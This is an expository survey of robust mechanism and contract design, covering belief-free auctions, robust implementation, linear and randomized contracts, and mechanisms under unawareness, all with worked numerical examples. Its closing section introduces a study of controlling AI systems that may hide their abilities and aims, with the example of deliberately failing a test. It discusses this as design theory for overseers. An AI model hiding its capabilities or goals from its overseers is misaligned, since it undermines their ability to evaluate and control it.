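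## Do the guarantees survive when the designer does not know what the participants believe?

A firm in a second-price auction can bid its true value without thinking about its rivals. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a firm's best bid depends on what it expects its rivals to bid. Suppose firms A and B are bidding for a licence. Ideally A would bid just above B, so it needs a belief about what the licence is worth to B. But B's bid also depends on what B thinks the licence is worth to A, so A needs a belief about that too, then a belief about what B thinks A believes, and so on without end. Game theorists call these first-order, second-order and higher-order beliefs.

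Most models assume that the firms' values come from a probability distribution that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A firm's value then determines its beliefs at every level, so the model need not specify each level separately. The designer also knows the distribution and can use it to choose the rules.

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson accepted treating the rules of an auction as common knowledge, but objected to treating one bidder's estimate of another's preferences the same way. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he wrote. Economists call this the Wilson doctrine, and many have taken it as a reason to use simple mechanisms. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, point out that this doesn't obviously follow, because a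 designer who knows less about the bidders could ask them more questions, including about their beliefs, and end up with a more complicated mechanism.

### An auction that relies on beliefs

A seller who does know the bidders' beliefs can profit greatly from them. Cremer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* when a seller can earn as much on average as if it knew the most each bidder would pay. This is often possible when the bidders' values are correlated, so that each bidder's value is evidence about the others'.

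Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, had already given an example. Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100, with these probabilities:

| | Bidder 2's value is 10 | Bidder 2's value is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1's value is 10** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Bidder 1's value is 100** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A bidder thinks the other bidder's value is 10 with probability 2/3 if their own value is 10, and with probability 1/3 if their own value is 100.

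Both bidders report their values, and whoever reports the higher value buys the object at that price. A coin flip settles ties. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, in which they receive 15 if the other bidder reports 10 and pay 30 if the other reports 100.

For an honest bidder with a value of 10, the bet is worth 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 0 on average. For a bidder with a value of 100 who reports 10, it is worth 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 30 = −15. The chance of buying the object for 10 is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 90 = 15 to this bidder, so lying gains nothing overall. If both bidders are honest, the seller earns 70 on average, the full value of the object to the bidder who values it more. Without the bets, the seller could refuse to sell for less than 100 and would earn 66⅔ on average.

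The extra 3⅓ depends on the seller knowing the bidders' beliefs exactly. If a bidder with a value of 100 thinks that the other's value is 10 with probability *p*, reporting 10 gains 90*p* − 30 on average, which is zero when *p* is 1/3 and positive when *p* is higher. A bidder with a value of 10 who slightly overestimates the chance that the other's value is 100 will expect to lose the bet and will stay away. The seller could leave the bidders some profit as a margin for error, but would need to know how large the errors might be.

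More capable bidders make this worse. The result assumes that bidders don't investigate one another before the auction, but Laohakunakorn notes that they often have the motive and opportunity to do so. A bidder with a value of 100 who discovers that the other bidder's value is 10 can report 10 and gain 60 on average, whereas the same discovery would be useless in a second-price auction.

Myerson acknowledged that the auction also has a bad equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10. The seller then receives 10 for the object and pays out 30 in bets every time. Myerson also gave a version of the payments meant to make honesty the only equilibrium, but it still depends on the designer knowing what the bidders believe.

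None of these economists recommended such auctions to real sellers. Cremer and McLean meant their result as a comment on how economists build models, according to Carroll's *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (2018). Brooks's *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) calls the result a paradox because values are usually correlated, so sellers should be extracting the full surplus everywhere, yet nobody sees them doing it.

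### Honesty when the others are honest

Dominant strategies would make beliefs irrelevant, but they are hard to find when one agent's information affects another's payoff. Suppose two oil companies each survey part of an oil field. To each company, the field is worth its own survey result plus half the other's. Both report their results, and the company with the higher report wins the field and pays one and a half times the loser's report. That price is what the field would have been worth to the winner if its own survey result had matched the loser's.

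If company B honestly reports *r*, the field is worth more to company A than its price exactly when A's own result is above *r*. An honest report from A wins in exactly those cases, so A should be honest whatever B's survey found. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because A can lose money by being honest when B is not. If A's result is 60, and B found only 20 but reports 50, an honest A would pay 75 for a field worth 70.

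Truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium if each agent does best by reporting its type honestly, whatever types the others have, provided that the others report honestly too. An agent that later learned everybody's type would not regret its report. It needs no beliefs about the others' types, but it still has to expect them to be honest. If each agent's payoff depends only on its own type and the outcome, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium exactly when it is a dominant strategy.

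In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked when a designer can achieve a rule whatever the agents believe. An ex post equilibrium is enough, since it doesn't depend on beliefs about types. It is also necessary, because an agent that is certain, rightly or wrongly, of everyone else's type will report truthfully only if that is best against those types. A designer who can't rule out any beliefs has to allow for an agent that is certain of any combination of types, so truthful reporting must be best against all of them, which is the ex post condition.

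The argument works only for a rule that assigns one outcome to each combination of types. Bergemann and Morris prove the equivalence for a wider class of settings, which they call separable, including those where the designer can choose the payments freely. The equivalence can fail if the designer accepts several outcomes in the same state, or if the payments have to balance.

A designer with that sort of flexibility may do better by letting the outcome depend on beliefs. Carroll describes a voting scheme by Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith that starts from a lottery, which picks one voter and enacts that voter's favourite outcome. Lotteries of this kind are essentially the only voting schemes with dominant strategies. Börgers and Smith let the voters look for a compromise first, but allow any voter to insist on the lottery. How people vote then depends on what they expect from the others, but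 they do at least as well as in the lottery whatever they expect, and better for some beliefs.

### When only the truth survives

An ex post equilibrium gives only partial implementation, so the mechanism may also have equilibria with bad outcomes. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) gives conditions under which a designer can rule out every bad equilibrium, whatever the participants believe.

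Suppose *I* towns share a flood barrier, and each has a private signal between 0 and 1 about the danger on its own stretch of river. The value of each extra metre of barrier to a town is its own signal plus γ times the sum of the others' signals. The designer asks for the signals, builds the barrier that is best for the towns together, and sets payments that make honesty an ex post equilibrium. Under these payments, a town's best report is

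own signal + γ × (sum of the others' true signals − sum of their reports).

A town that expects the others to understate the danger will exaggerate to make up for it. A forecaster can find the possible reports by eliminating those that no belief would justify. At first, another town's report could be wrong by as much as 1, so a town's best report is wrong by at most γ(*I* − 1). If every town knows this about the others, the largest possible error falls to [γ(*I* − 1)]² in the next round, then to [γ(*I* − 1)]³, and so on.

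With three towns and γ = 0.3, the largest error is 0.6 after one round, 0.36 after two and less than 0.01 after ten. Only honest reports survive every round. If γ is 0.5, the largest error stays at 1. γ must therefore be below 1/(*I* − 1), which is one half for three agents and one ninth for ten.

A cleverer mechanism would not help when γ is too large. Take three towns with γ = 0.5, and suppose a town with signal θ is certain that both others have signal 1 − θ. To this town, each metre of barrier is worth θ + 0.5 × 2(1 − θ) = 1, whatever θ is. A town with a signal of 0.2 and a town with a signal of 0.9 then want the same things, so either could reasonably do whatever the other would do, and no mechanism can tell them apart. Integer games and small chances of error, which help a designer when the agents know one another's preferences, do not help here either.

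A forecaster who knows that a group's members share the same interests can't conclude from this alone that they will report honestly. If γ is 1, every town cares about the total danger and wants the same barrier, so none has a reason to lie when the others are honest. But 1 is not below 1/(*I* − 1), even with two towns, and each might misreport because it expects the other to.

Even when γ is small enough, the forecast assumes that the agents can carry out the elimination and expect the others to do the same. With γ = 0, one round is enough, because honesty is then a dominant strategy. As γ approaches the limit, the towns need more and more rounds to get close to the truth.

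### More than one piece of information

Each town's private information fits into a single number. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) studies agents whose information has several dimensions and also matters to other agents. It allows any payments but excludes rules that use chance. In almost all such settings, the only rules with an ex post equilibrium choose the same outcome whatever the agents know.

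The proof shows that for any other rule, certain rates at which one piece of information can make up for another would have to be the same for all agents. Suppose an oil company knows both how much oil a field contains and how much sulphur is in the oil. A rival with a better refinery would need less extra oil to make up for the same amount of sulphur. Jehiel and colleagues show that the rates match only if the agents' valuations satisfy a system of differential equations, and valuations without some special structure do not satisfy it.

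Bergemann and Morris reply that special structure is fairly common in economics. For example, the equations cause no trouble if the agents have the same interests, and symmetry between the agents can also help. The theorem also doesn't affect a second-price auction in which each bidder knows its own value. But it does mean that a designer usually can't get useful advice from several experts, each of whom knows many things that matter to the others, without relying on what the experts believe about each other.

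### How a small doubt becomes a large one

Sequential mechanisms like those Moore and Repullo invented can achieve non-monotonic rules, but they rely on the agents knowing the state. In Carroll's example, a seller makes a product worth 60 to a buyer if its quality is high and 40 if it is low. The parties want a price of 30 for high quality and 20 for low. Both can see the quality, but a court can't.

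The buyer reports the quality. If the seller challenges a report of low quality, the buyer pays a large fine and can then buy the product for 55. A buyer who lied will accept, since the product is worth 60. The seller therefore gains by challenging a lie, and the threat of a challenge leads the buyer to report truthfully.

In 2012, Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even a small chance of misjudging the quality can leave the seller unsure of it after the buyer disagrees. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, and each party independently misjudges the quality one time in a thousand. The seller judges the quality to be high, but the buyer, whom the seller expects to be honest, reports that it is low. One of them must be mistaken, and it is equally likely to be either. The seller was 99.9% sure of the quality before hearing the report and is only 50% sure afterwards.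 The seller would still end up 50% sure if mistakes happened one time in a million.

A buyer who saw low quality will probably refuse to pay 55, so the seller becomes reluctant to challenge. Once the buyer realises this, lying becomes attractive. Aghion and colleagues proved that any sequential mechanism for a rule that is not monotonic has an unwanted equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts about the state. Achieving the extra rules that sequential mechanisms seemed to allow therefore depends on the agents having almost no doubt about the state, or about what the others know.

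### Forecasting without knowing what the players know

A forecaster often faces an auction whose rules somebody else has chosen, without knowing what information the bidders have. The forecaster can still work out every result that could occur. To do this, the forecaster imagines a mediator who knows the true values and privately recommends a bid to each bidder. Each bidder knows only their own recommendation and how the mediator chooses all the recommendations. If no bidder would gain by bidding something else, the result is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

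Bergemann and Morris proved that these are exactly the results that could arise in some equilibrium under some information the bidders might have. This works because a bidder's equilibrium bid can stand in for whatever information made it the best bid, as *Information in the first price auction* explains. The conditions are linear inequalities, so the whole set is much easier to study than a long list of possible information structures.

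Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, used this method to find the lowest bids that a first-price auction can produce. In a simple case, an object is worth the same amount *v* to two bidders, and *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is no minimum price, so the object always sells, and its average value is 1/2. The seller's revenue depends heavily on what the bidders know:

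| What the bidders know | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|
| Both know *v*, or neither knows anything about it | 1/2 |
| One knows *v* and the other knows nothing | 1/3 |
| Each has an independent signal, and *v* equals the higher signal | 1/6 |

No information could push revenue below 1/6. Let β(*v*) be the winning bid when the object is worth *v*, and suppose that β rises with *v* and each bidder wins half the time. Pick any value *w*. A bidder could raise all their bids below β(*w*) to exactly β(*w*), and would then win every time the object is worth less than *w*. In equilibrium this must not be profitable, so

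*w*²/2 − *w*β(*w*) ≤ ½ × (*w*²/2 − ∫₀ʷ β(*v*) d*v*).

The left side is the profit from always winning at the higher price, and the right side is the profit from winning half the time at the old prices. Rearranging gives

β(*w*) ≥ *w*/4 + (1/2*w*) ∫₀ʷ β(*v*) d*v*.

Bids can't be negative, so the winning bid must be at least *w*/4. Putting *w*/4 into the integral raises the minimum to 5*w*/16, and repeating the step raises it to 21*w*/64. The minimum keeps rising towards *w*/3, and the average of *v*/3 is 1/6. Bergemann and colleagues show that the bound also holds without the simplifying assumptions. The information in the last row of the table reaches it exactly when each bidder bids a third of their signal.

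This forecast covers bidders who may know much more than the forecaster, but it is loose, since revenue could be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. It can also leave open who wins. If two bidders have independent values and each knows only the other's value, there is an equilibrium in which the object always goes to the bidder who values it less. Assuming that bidders at least know their own values narrows the range considerably.

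The bound also requires bidders to start from the same probabilities before they receive different information. Without this assumption, everyone could bid zero because each bidder wrongly expects someone else to bid high.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A designer who doesn't know the agents' beliefs can choose the mechanism with the best worst-case guarantee. The obvious objection is that nobody chooses the agents' beliefs to hurt the designer. Brooks, who has helped develop this approach, lists "overly pessimistic" among its drawbacks and says economists are still struggling to justify it.

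One of Brooks's examples shows how pessimistic it can be to judge procedures by their worst case. Two people have 100 to divide, and if they can't agree, only 70 will be left. If both knew how the 70 would be split, they could easily agree to take 15 more each. But with some information they might have, no procedure would give any chance of agreement if they were free to refuse its result. The same is true whenever more than two thirds of the total would be left. A designer who looked only at the worst case would conclude that every procedure was equally useless.

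Chung and Ely defend caution in auctions. Their seller is confident about the distribution of values, perhaps from past sales, but has no evidence about what the bidders believe. In Myerson's example, a seller who refuses to sell for less than 100 earns 66⅔ on average, whatever the bidders believe. Chung and Ely ask whether another auction could do better for every set of beliefs.

Suppose a bidder with a value of 100 has the beliefs given earlier, but a bidder with a value of 10 thinks the other's value is equally likely to be 10 or 100. The bidder with a value of 10 will accept a side bet only if they would receive at least as much when the other reports 10 as they would pay when the other reports 100. The stake has to be 45 each way to stop a bidder with a value of 100 from lying. But by the seller's probabilities, an honest bidder who reports 10 wins that bet two times in three, which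 costs the seller 15 on average. Revenue falls from 70 to 55, well below what the seller would earn by insisting on a price of 100.

For a large class of auctions, Chung and Ely construct beliefs for the bidders and prove that under them no mechanism beats the best one with dominant strategies. A seller who thought these beliefs were the most likely would therefore make the same choice as a cautious seller. This is a good answer to the objection that only a pessimist would use dominant strategies, but it doesn't give the seller a reason to expect those beliefs.

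Glover, Liang and their co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2009 without worst-case reasoning. Their seller is unsure how strongly two bidders' values are correlated and assigns a probability to each possible level of correlation. If those probabilities are spread widely enough, the auction with the highest average revenue gives each bidder a dominant strategy.

Chung and Ely's proof requires the distribution of values to satisfy a regularity condition. They give an example where this condition fails and, whatever the seller thinks the bidders believe, some auction with side bets earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction. Brooks adds that the seller may also be able to guarantee more by assuming that everyone starts from the same probabilities, if that assumption is justified.

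Even in the regular case, a seller can sometimes add to the dominant-strategy auction without weakening its guarantee. With three bidders, for example, the seller could let two of them bet with each other on the third's value, settle the bet using the third's report, and charge a commission. The bet gives none of the three a reason to misreport their own value, and the seller earns more whenever the two disagree enough to bet.

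## What can be guaranteed when the agent has options the designer has not thought of?

A bidder in a sealed-bid auction can only name a sum, even if it holds beliefs that the seller cannot guess. Most people who work for others have many more options. Suppose a farmer works a landowner's field, which can produce a crop worth anything from 0 to 100. The landowner knows one way to farm it, which always produces a crop worth 100 and costs the farmer 25 in labour and seed. The farmer may know others. The landowner never sees the work, so the payment can depend only on what the crop is worth.

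A landowner who was sure the farmer had only the known method could offer a bonus of 26 for a crop worth 100 and nothing for a smaller one. The farmer would earn 1 after costs by using that method, and the landowner would keep 74.

But suppose the farmer could also scatter some old seed and go home. This costs nothing, and it produces a full crop one year in 26 and nothing in other years. The farmer then earns a twenty-sixth of the bonus on average, which is 1. If the odds are slightly better than one in 26, the farmer will prefer the old seed, and the landowner's average income will fall from 74 to about 2.85.

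In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asked which contract is best for a designer who cannot rule out such surprises. In the model, an action consists of a probability for each possible output and a nonnegative cost to the agent. The designer knows some of the agent's actions, but the agent may also have any others. The designer chooses a payment *w*(*y*) ≥ 0 for each output *y*. The agent then takes the action with the highest average payment after costs, and the designer keeps *y* − *w*(*y*). The designer compares contracts by their worst-case guarantee, the lowest average income possible under any set of actions that includes the known ones.

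### A share of the crop

The landowner could give the farmer a fixed share α of the field's output instead of a bonus. Economists call this a linear contract, and its guarantee follows in three steps.

1. The farmer could use the known method and earn 100α − 25. Extra options never hurt an agent that chooses alone, so whatever the farmer does instead must earn at least as much after costs.
2. Costs are never negative, so the farmer's average payment is also at least 100α − 25.
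3. The landowner receives (1 − α)/α for every 1 that the farmer receives. The landowner's average income is therefore at least (1 − α)/α × (100α − 25).

| Farmer's share | Landowner's income if the farmer uses the known method | Landowner's worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74 | 2.85 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

The best share is 50%. In general, if the known action produces *Y* on average and costs *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*Y*) and the guarantee is (√*Y* − √*c*)². A designer who knows several actions should base the share on the one with the largest √*Y* − √*c*.

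These minimums are exact. With a half share, the farmer earns 25 from the known method. If the farmer discovered a free method that produced slightly more than 50, it would earn him slightly more than 25, so he would switch, and the landowner's income would drop from 50 to about 25. It can't drop further, because the farmer would switch only to a method that produces more than 50.

### Why no other contract does better

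Carroll proved that no deterministic contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. The proof is easiest to follow on a graph of payment against output, where a contract is a curve. An action with an uncertain result corresponds to an average of points on the curve. For example, an action that produces 0 or 100 with equal probability lies halfway between the points for 0 and 100. Every possible action therefore lies in the region filled by straight lines between points on the curve.

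1. Let *V* be the most the agent can earn after costs from the known actions. The agent will never take an action with an average payment below *V*, so only the part of the region at or above height *V* matters.
2. Find the point *Q* in that part where the designer's average income is lowest. Apart from some trivial cases, *Q* is on the left edge of the region at height *V*.
3. Draw a straight line that touches the region at *Q* and has the whole curve on or below it. Treat this line as a new contract.
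4. The new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every output, so the agent can still earn at least *V*. Along the line, the designer's income rises with the agent's payment. The designer is therefore sure of at least the income at *Q*.
5. If the line includes a fixed payment that the agent receives even for zero output, remove it. The agent's choices stay the same and the designer saves money. What remains is a share of output.

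For the bonus of 26, *V* is 1. The point *Q* is at an average crop of about 3.85, on the straight line from no crop and no payment to a crop of 100 and a payment of 26. The 26% share contract pays along this same line, so the two contracts have the same guarantee.

By the same reasoning, a bonus of 50 guarantees the landowner 25, as a half share does. By the theorem, no contract guarantees more than the best share, but others can guarantee as much. The two tie here because the known method always produces 100, so what the contract pays for smaller crops doesn't matter. If bad weather sometimes reduced the crop to 80, a half share would still pay the farmer 40, while the bonus would pay nothing. The known method would then be worth more to the farmer under the share, and the landowner's guarantee would be higher. Carroll shows that only linear contracts are optimal if every known action, apart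 from doing nothing, has some chance of producing any possible output.

The landowner can't raise the guarantee by offering several contracts and learning from the farmer's choice, as the railway did with its tickets. A farmer with a secret method would pick a different contract from an ordinary farmer only if it paid at least as much for using that method. The method produces the same crop under either contract, so anything extra the farmer gets comes out of the landowner's income.

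An obvious objection is that large crops do not grow for free. Carroll extends the theorem to a designer who knows a lower bound on the cost of each level of average output, and a linear contract, possibly with a fixed payment added, is still optimal. This knowledge can raise the guarantee. If the landowner knew that an average crop of *y* must cost the farmer at least *y*²/400, the free crop of 50 would be impossible, and a half share would guarantee 50 instead of 25.

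The same guarantee holds even if the agent can have at most one action the designer hasn't thought of, provided that action could be almost anything. The theorem would no longer apply if the designer knew that every unknown action closely resembled a known one.

### Earlier arguments for sharing

Real contracts often simply pay the agent a share of the result, whereas the optimal contracts in textbook models tend to be complicated schedules that depend on the exact probability of each result. In 1987 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested that people like linear contracts like these because they are robust, but doubted that a traditional model, which assigns a probability to everything, could show this well.

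In 1978, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro judged a contract by the fraction of the possible gains that it secures for the designer in the worst case. In a simple version, a crop of *y* costs the farmer *y*²/2*k*, and the landowner doesn't know *k*. A farmer who keeps a share α of the crop produces α*k*, which leaves the landowner with α(1 − α)*k*. The most that the two could gain together is *k*/2, so the landowner gets a fraction 2α(1 − α) of the possible gains. This fraction is highest when α is one half, and the landowner then gets half of the possible gains whatever *k* is.

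Hurwicz and Shapiro assumed costs of this quadratic form, and Carroll remarks that their proof gives no economic intuition. Carroll's theorem holds for any set of known actions and has a clear explanation. The only thing the designer knows about an agent with unknown options is the least it will accept. If the agent is paid a share of the output, that minimum also sets a minimum for the designer.

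The first step of the argument can fail when someone stands between the designer and the agent. Suppose the landowner gives a share to a steward, who hires the farmer. If the farmer discovers the old-seed trick, the steward may have to pay more to get the field farmed properly, so a new option for the farmer can make the steward worse off. Daniel Walton and Carroll studied such organisations in 2022 and found conditions under which a linear contract is still the best the designer can do.

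### Drawing the share by lot

Carroll's theorem does not cover randomized contracts, which can guarantee the designer more. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that whenever the best linear contract gives the agent a positive share, the designer can raise the guarantee by tossing a coin to choose between that share and a slightly smaller one.

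Suppose the landowner flips a coin and offers the farmer a 50% share on heads and a 40% share on tails. Offered alone, the 50% share guarantees the landowner 25 and the 40% share guarantees 22.5. Under the 40% share, the landowner does worst if the farmer has a free method that produces slightly more than 37.5, but a farmer with a 50% share would ignore that method and use the known one. Under the 50% share, the landowner does worst if the free method produces slightly more than 50. A farmer with a 40% share would use that method too, so the landowner would get 25 on heads and 30 on tails, or 27.5 on average. No set of options gives a lower average, because the same set has to reduce the landowner's income under both shares.

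Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best possible lottery. It uses only linear contracts, so the farmer always ends up with a simple share. If *U*(α) is what the farmer can earn from known actions with share α, the guarantee is the highest value of

*U*(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

For the field, *U*(α) is 100α − 25. Its highest value is about 38.2, at a share of about 62%, the largest in the lottery. The landowner draws a share between 0 and 62%, with larger shares somewhat more likely. About three times in ten, the share is too small to cover the cost of the known method. These draws are still useful because they save the landowner money if the farmer has a good free method.

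The improvement can be much larger when the known method is expensive. If it cost 81 instead of 25, the best single share would guarantee only 1, while the best lottery would guarantee about 4.7. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio between the two guarantees has no upper limit.

A lottery helps only if the farmer has the same options whichever share is drawn. If the farmer could have only the 37.5 method after drawing 40%, and only the 50 method after drawing 50%, each share would produce its own worst case and the landowner would gain nothing from the lottery. This seems to be a real concern with a capable agent, which may start looking for shortcuts only after it has seen the contract.

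### When the agent can try again

The farmer in these examples chooses one method and has to accept the result, but an inventor can often try an idea, see how it turns out, and then try another. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu made this one change to Carroll's model in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (2025) and reached a very different conclusion.

Suppose an investor knows of one design that an inventor could develop at a cost of 25 to produce something worth 100. The inventor may have other ideas, can try as many as they like, and hands over one result at the end. If the inventor receives half the result's value and finds something worth slightly more than 50 at no cost, they will stop there. Their payment is already slightly more than 25, and developing the known design would cost 25 but raise the payment by less than that, to 50. The investor gets about 25, and no other share guarantees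 more.

The investor does better with a debt contract, under which the investor collects everything up to a fixed amount and the inventor keeps the rest. If the amount is 75, the discovery worth 50 earns the inventor nothing, so the inventor has no reason to stop there. Any result at which the inventor would choose to stop is worth more than 75, so the contract guarantees the investor 75. No contract could guarantee more, because the known design is worth only 75 after costs and may be the only option.

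A debt contract would be very bad for the landowner. A farmer who kept everything above 74 would have the same reason to scatter old seed as one who received a bonus of 26. When the old seed fails, as it usually does, the farmer cannot go back and plant the field properly. An inventor whose long shot fails, however, can still develop the known design, so the investor has no reason to discourage long shots.

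Durandard and colleagues also describe every contract that achieves the best guarantee. Let *s* be the value of the known project after costs. Such a contract pays the agent nothing for results worth less than *s*, and for better results it pays at most the excess above *s*. If the agent carries out the known project, the average payment must equal that project's cost. The agent is then only just willing to carry it out, but a slightly more generous contract guarantees almost as much. If the investor knows of several projects, the guarantee may fall short of their full value, though the best contract still pays nothing for poor results.

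Before choosing between these contracts, a designer needs to know whether the agent gets one attempt or many. Even if the agent's objective and the known action are the same, a single attempt calls for rewarding every bit of output, while many attempts call for rewarding only the best results.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The landowner's problem would disappear if the farmer could pay in advance. The farmer could rent the field for 75 and keep the whole crop, and the landowner would have 75 whatever happened next. Sharing is the best solution only because the contract cannot require the farmer to pay anything, either at the start or after a bad harvest.

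The model also assumes that the farmer cannot benefit privately from a bad result. Suppose the landowner suspects that some unknown method would bring the farmer a private benefit of up to 11, perhaps from selling part of the crop on the side. The best share then rises to 60%, and the guarantee falls from 25 to 16. If the private benefit could reach 75, no contract would guarantee the landowner anything. Carroll therefore warns against applying the model to agents who might steal all the output.

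For the guarantee to protect the landowner, the crop must also be measured correctly and be the only thing the landowner cares about. A farmer could wet the grain before weighing it, or exhaust the soil, without violating the guarantee.

Carroll assumes that the designer and the agent agree on how likely each action is to produce each outcome, even though the designer cannot list all the actions. If the farmer wrongly believed that old seed produces a good crop most years, the landowner could end up with nothing, however good the contract. In this respect, the guarantee is safer with a more competent agent. It also depends on the agent being able to carry out the action the designer knows about.

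### Options the designer has no concept of

A share lets the farmer use a secret method without explaining it. But sometimes the designer has to make the decision, and the best choice may be one that only the agent has thought of. The designer then needs the agent to reveal it.

Game theorists distinguish never having thought of a possibility, which Pram and Schipper (2025) call unawareness, from an ordinary lack of information. Their paper, *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, gives the example of a builder who tells a client that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The statement is true whether or not there is a bomb, so it contains no information. But a client who had never thought of bombs can now ask how likely they are and what the delay would cost. Someone who is unaware of a possibility can't ask about it or draw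 conclusions when nobody mentions it, as someone who only lacks information can.

Unawareness can make even a second-price auction inefficient. Suppose an object is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Ben, but Ben has never thought of one of its uses and believes it is worth 1. Ann bids 2, Ben bids 1, and Ann wins and pays 1. Both have bid honestly, and honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the object has gone to the person who values it less. Ann could have told Ben about the missing use, but he would then have bid 3 and won, so she keeps quiet to protect her gain of 1.

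In Pram and Schipper's solution, each agent tells a mediator how much it values the possible outcomes and mentions every consideration it knows of. The mediator combines these considerations into one list and announces it. The agents then revise their valuations using the full list, and the process ends when nobody has anything to add, which takes at most three rounds. The mediator then chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges the agents by the Vickrey, Clarke and Groves method, as in the street-closing example.

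An extra payment gives the agents a reason to share their ideas. If a single agent was the first to mention everything on the final list, the others pay it a reward large enough to cover the most it could have lost by speaking up. In the example, Ann mentions the missing use and Ben wins the object. He pays 2 for it and another 1 to Ann, so she gains 1 whether or not she speaks up.

An agent can misreport its awareness only by hiding an idea, since nobody can describe an idea they don't have. To get agents to share their ideas, the designer therefore only has to make sure that sharing more leaves an agent at least as well off as sharing less. This resolves the apparent conflict with the theorem of Jehiel and colleagues, by which a designer can rarely get useful advice from agents whose knowledge matters to one another, as Ann's idea matters to Ben.

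The designer cannot announce in advance which outcome will follow from ideas nobody has mentioned, but can promise to choose the most valuable outcome given the final list. Pram and Schipper suggest that a court could check afterwards whether the designer kept this promise.

But agents may be reluctant to take part. Ben paid his full value of 3 and gained nothing, and with slightly different numbers he could have lost money. An agent that suspects others know of things it hasn't considered might stay away to avoid paying for their ideas. Pram and Schipper avoid this problem in a version for buying complex projects, where the buyer pays the reward and no seller loses by taking part.

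### Revealing options one at a time

With a single expert there are no other agents to pay a reward. In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2024) considers an investor who takes advice from a broker with different interests. There are three assets, and the exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The table shows what each asset is worth to the investor and to the broker.

| | Asset A | Asset B | Asset C |
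|---|---|---|---|
| **Investor, favourable rate** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Investor, unfavourable rate** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Broker, either rate** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The investor has never thought about exchange rates and knows only what each asset is worth on average. Asset B is best, giving the investor 3 and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would choose A when the rate is favourable and B when it isn't. This would raise the investor's average to 5 but cut the broker's to 1, so the broker says nothing.

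The investor can change this by promising to keep the current plan unless the broker agrees to replace it. The broker can then explain exchange rates without any risk. The investor looks for the best new plan that gives the broker at least 2, and proposes C when the rate is favourable and B when it isn't. The investor gets 4 and the broker gets 3, so both are better off.

The broker can still profit by choosing what to reveal first. Suppose the investor doesn't know about asset B either, and starts with A, which gives the investor 2 and the broker nothing. If the broker revealed everything at once, the investor would propose A and B and leave the broker with 1. The broker does better by mentioning asset B first, waiting until the investor switches to B, which secures 2 for the broker, and then bringing up exchange rates. The investor ends up with 4 instead of 5 because it didn't know all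 its options at the start.

Piermont proves that this procedure can achieve anything that any other voluntary procedure could. An expert can always pretend to know less, so no procedure can achieve a result in which the expert would have done better by knowing less. Repeated proposals can achieve every other result. The promise to keep the old plan is essential, because without it no procedure can guarantee that the expert reveals everything. Piermont doubts that a politician could credibly make such a promise by giving a scientific adviser a veto over each new draft of a law.

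The investor also doesn't need to guess what the broker is holding back. The investor gets the best worst-case guarantee by proposing the best plan currently available in every round, as if the broker had nothing more to reveal. Further revelations cannot hurt, because the investor can always propose the old plan again, so the worst case is that the broker reveals nothing more.

All this assumes that the investor can evaluate an option once someone has described it, and that new ideas don't change the value of the old plans. These assumptions are reasonable for exchange rates but much less so when the expert is far more capable, as with the eleventh-century householder and the air conditioner. Piermont also finds that if each side can think of plans that the other cannot, there may be no procedure that gets both sides to reveal everything and always ends with an efficient plan.

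## What if the agent can hide its abilities and its aims?

The landowner knew that the farmer wanted money, though not every method the farmer could use, and the investor knew which assets the broker preferred. A designer may know neither what an agent wants nor what it can do, and the agent may gain by hiding both. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies this case. The paper is motivated by AI systems but treats them simply as agents that respond to incentives, so much of the theory would apply equally to a new employee.

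Their designer assigns a probability to each type of agent, whereas Carroll's landowner prepared for the worst. A type covers the agent's preferences, the actions it can take, its initial beliefs and how much it will learn before acting. The agent first sends a report, which can be anything it does before the designer settles the rules, such as taking a test or working through a trial period. It then learns something about the situation and acts. Its payoff is the action's value to it plus a reward from the designer, who can also forbid actions.

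### Weakness is easier to fake than strength

A fluent French speaker can fail a French exam on purpose, but a beginner can't pass one just by deciding to. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes this kind of evidence as something an agent can hide but not fabricate. The idea goes back to Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), in which the messages an agent can send depend on its true type.

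Limits on lying can break the revelation principle, the principle that a designer loses nothing by asking for honest reports. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) retells an example from Green and Laffont that works like this. Candidates for a job are weak, average or strong, and all want the senior post. Weak and average candidates can exaggerate by at most one grade. The employer wants the average and strong candidates in the senior post and the weak ones in the junior post.

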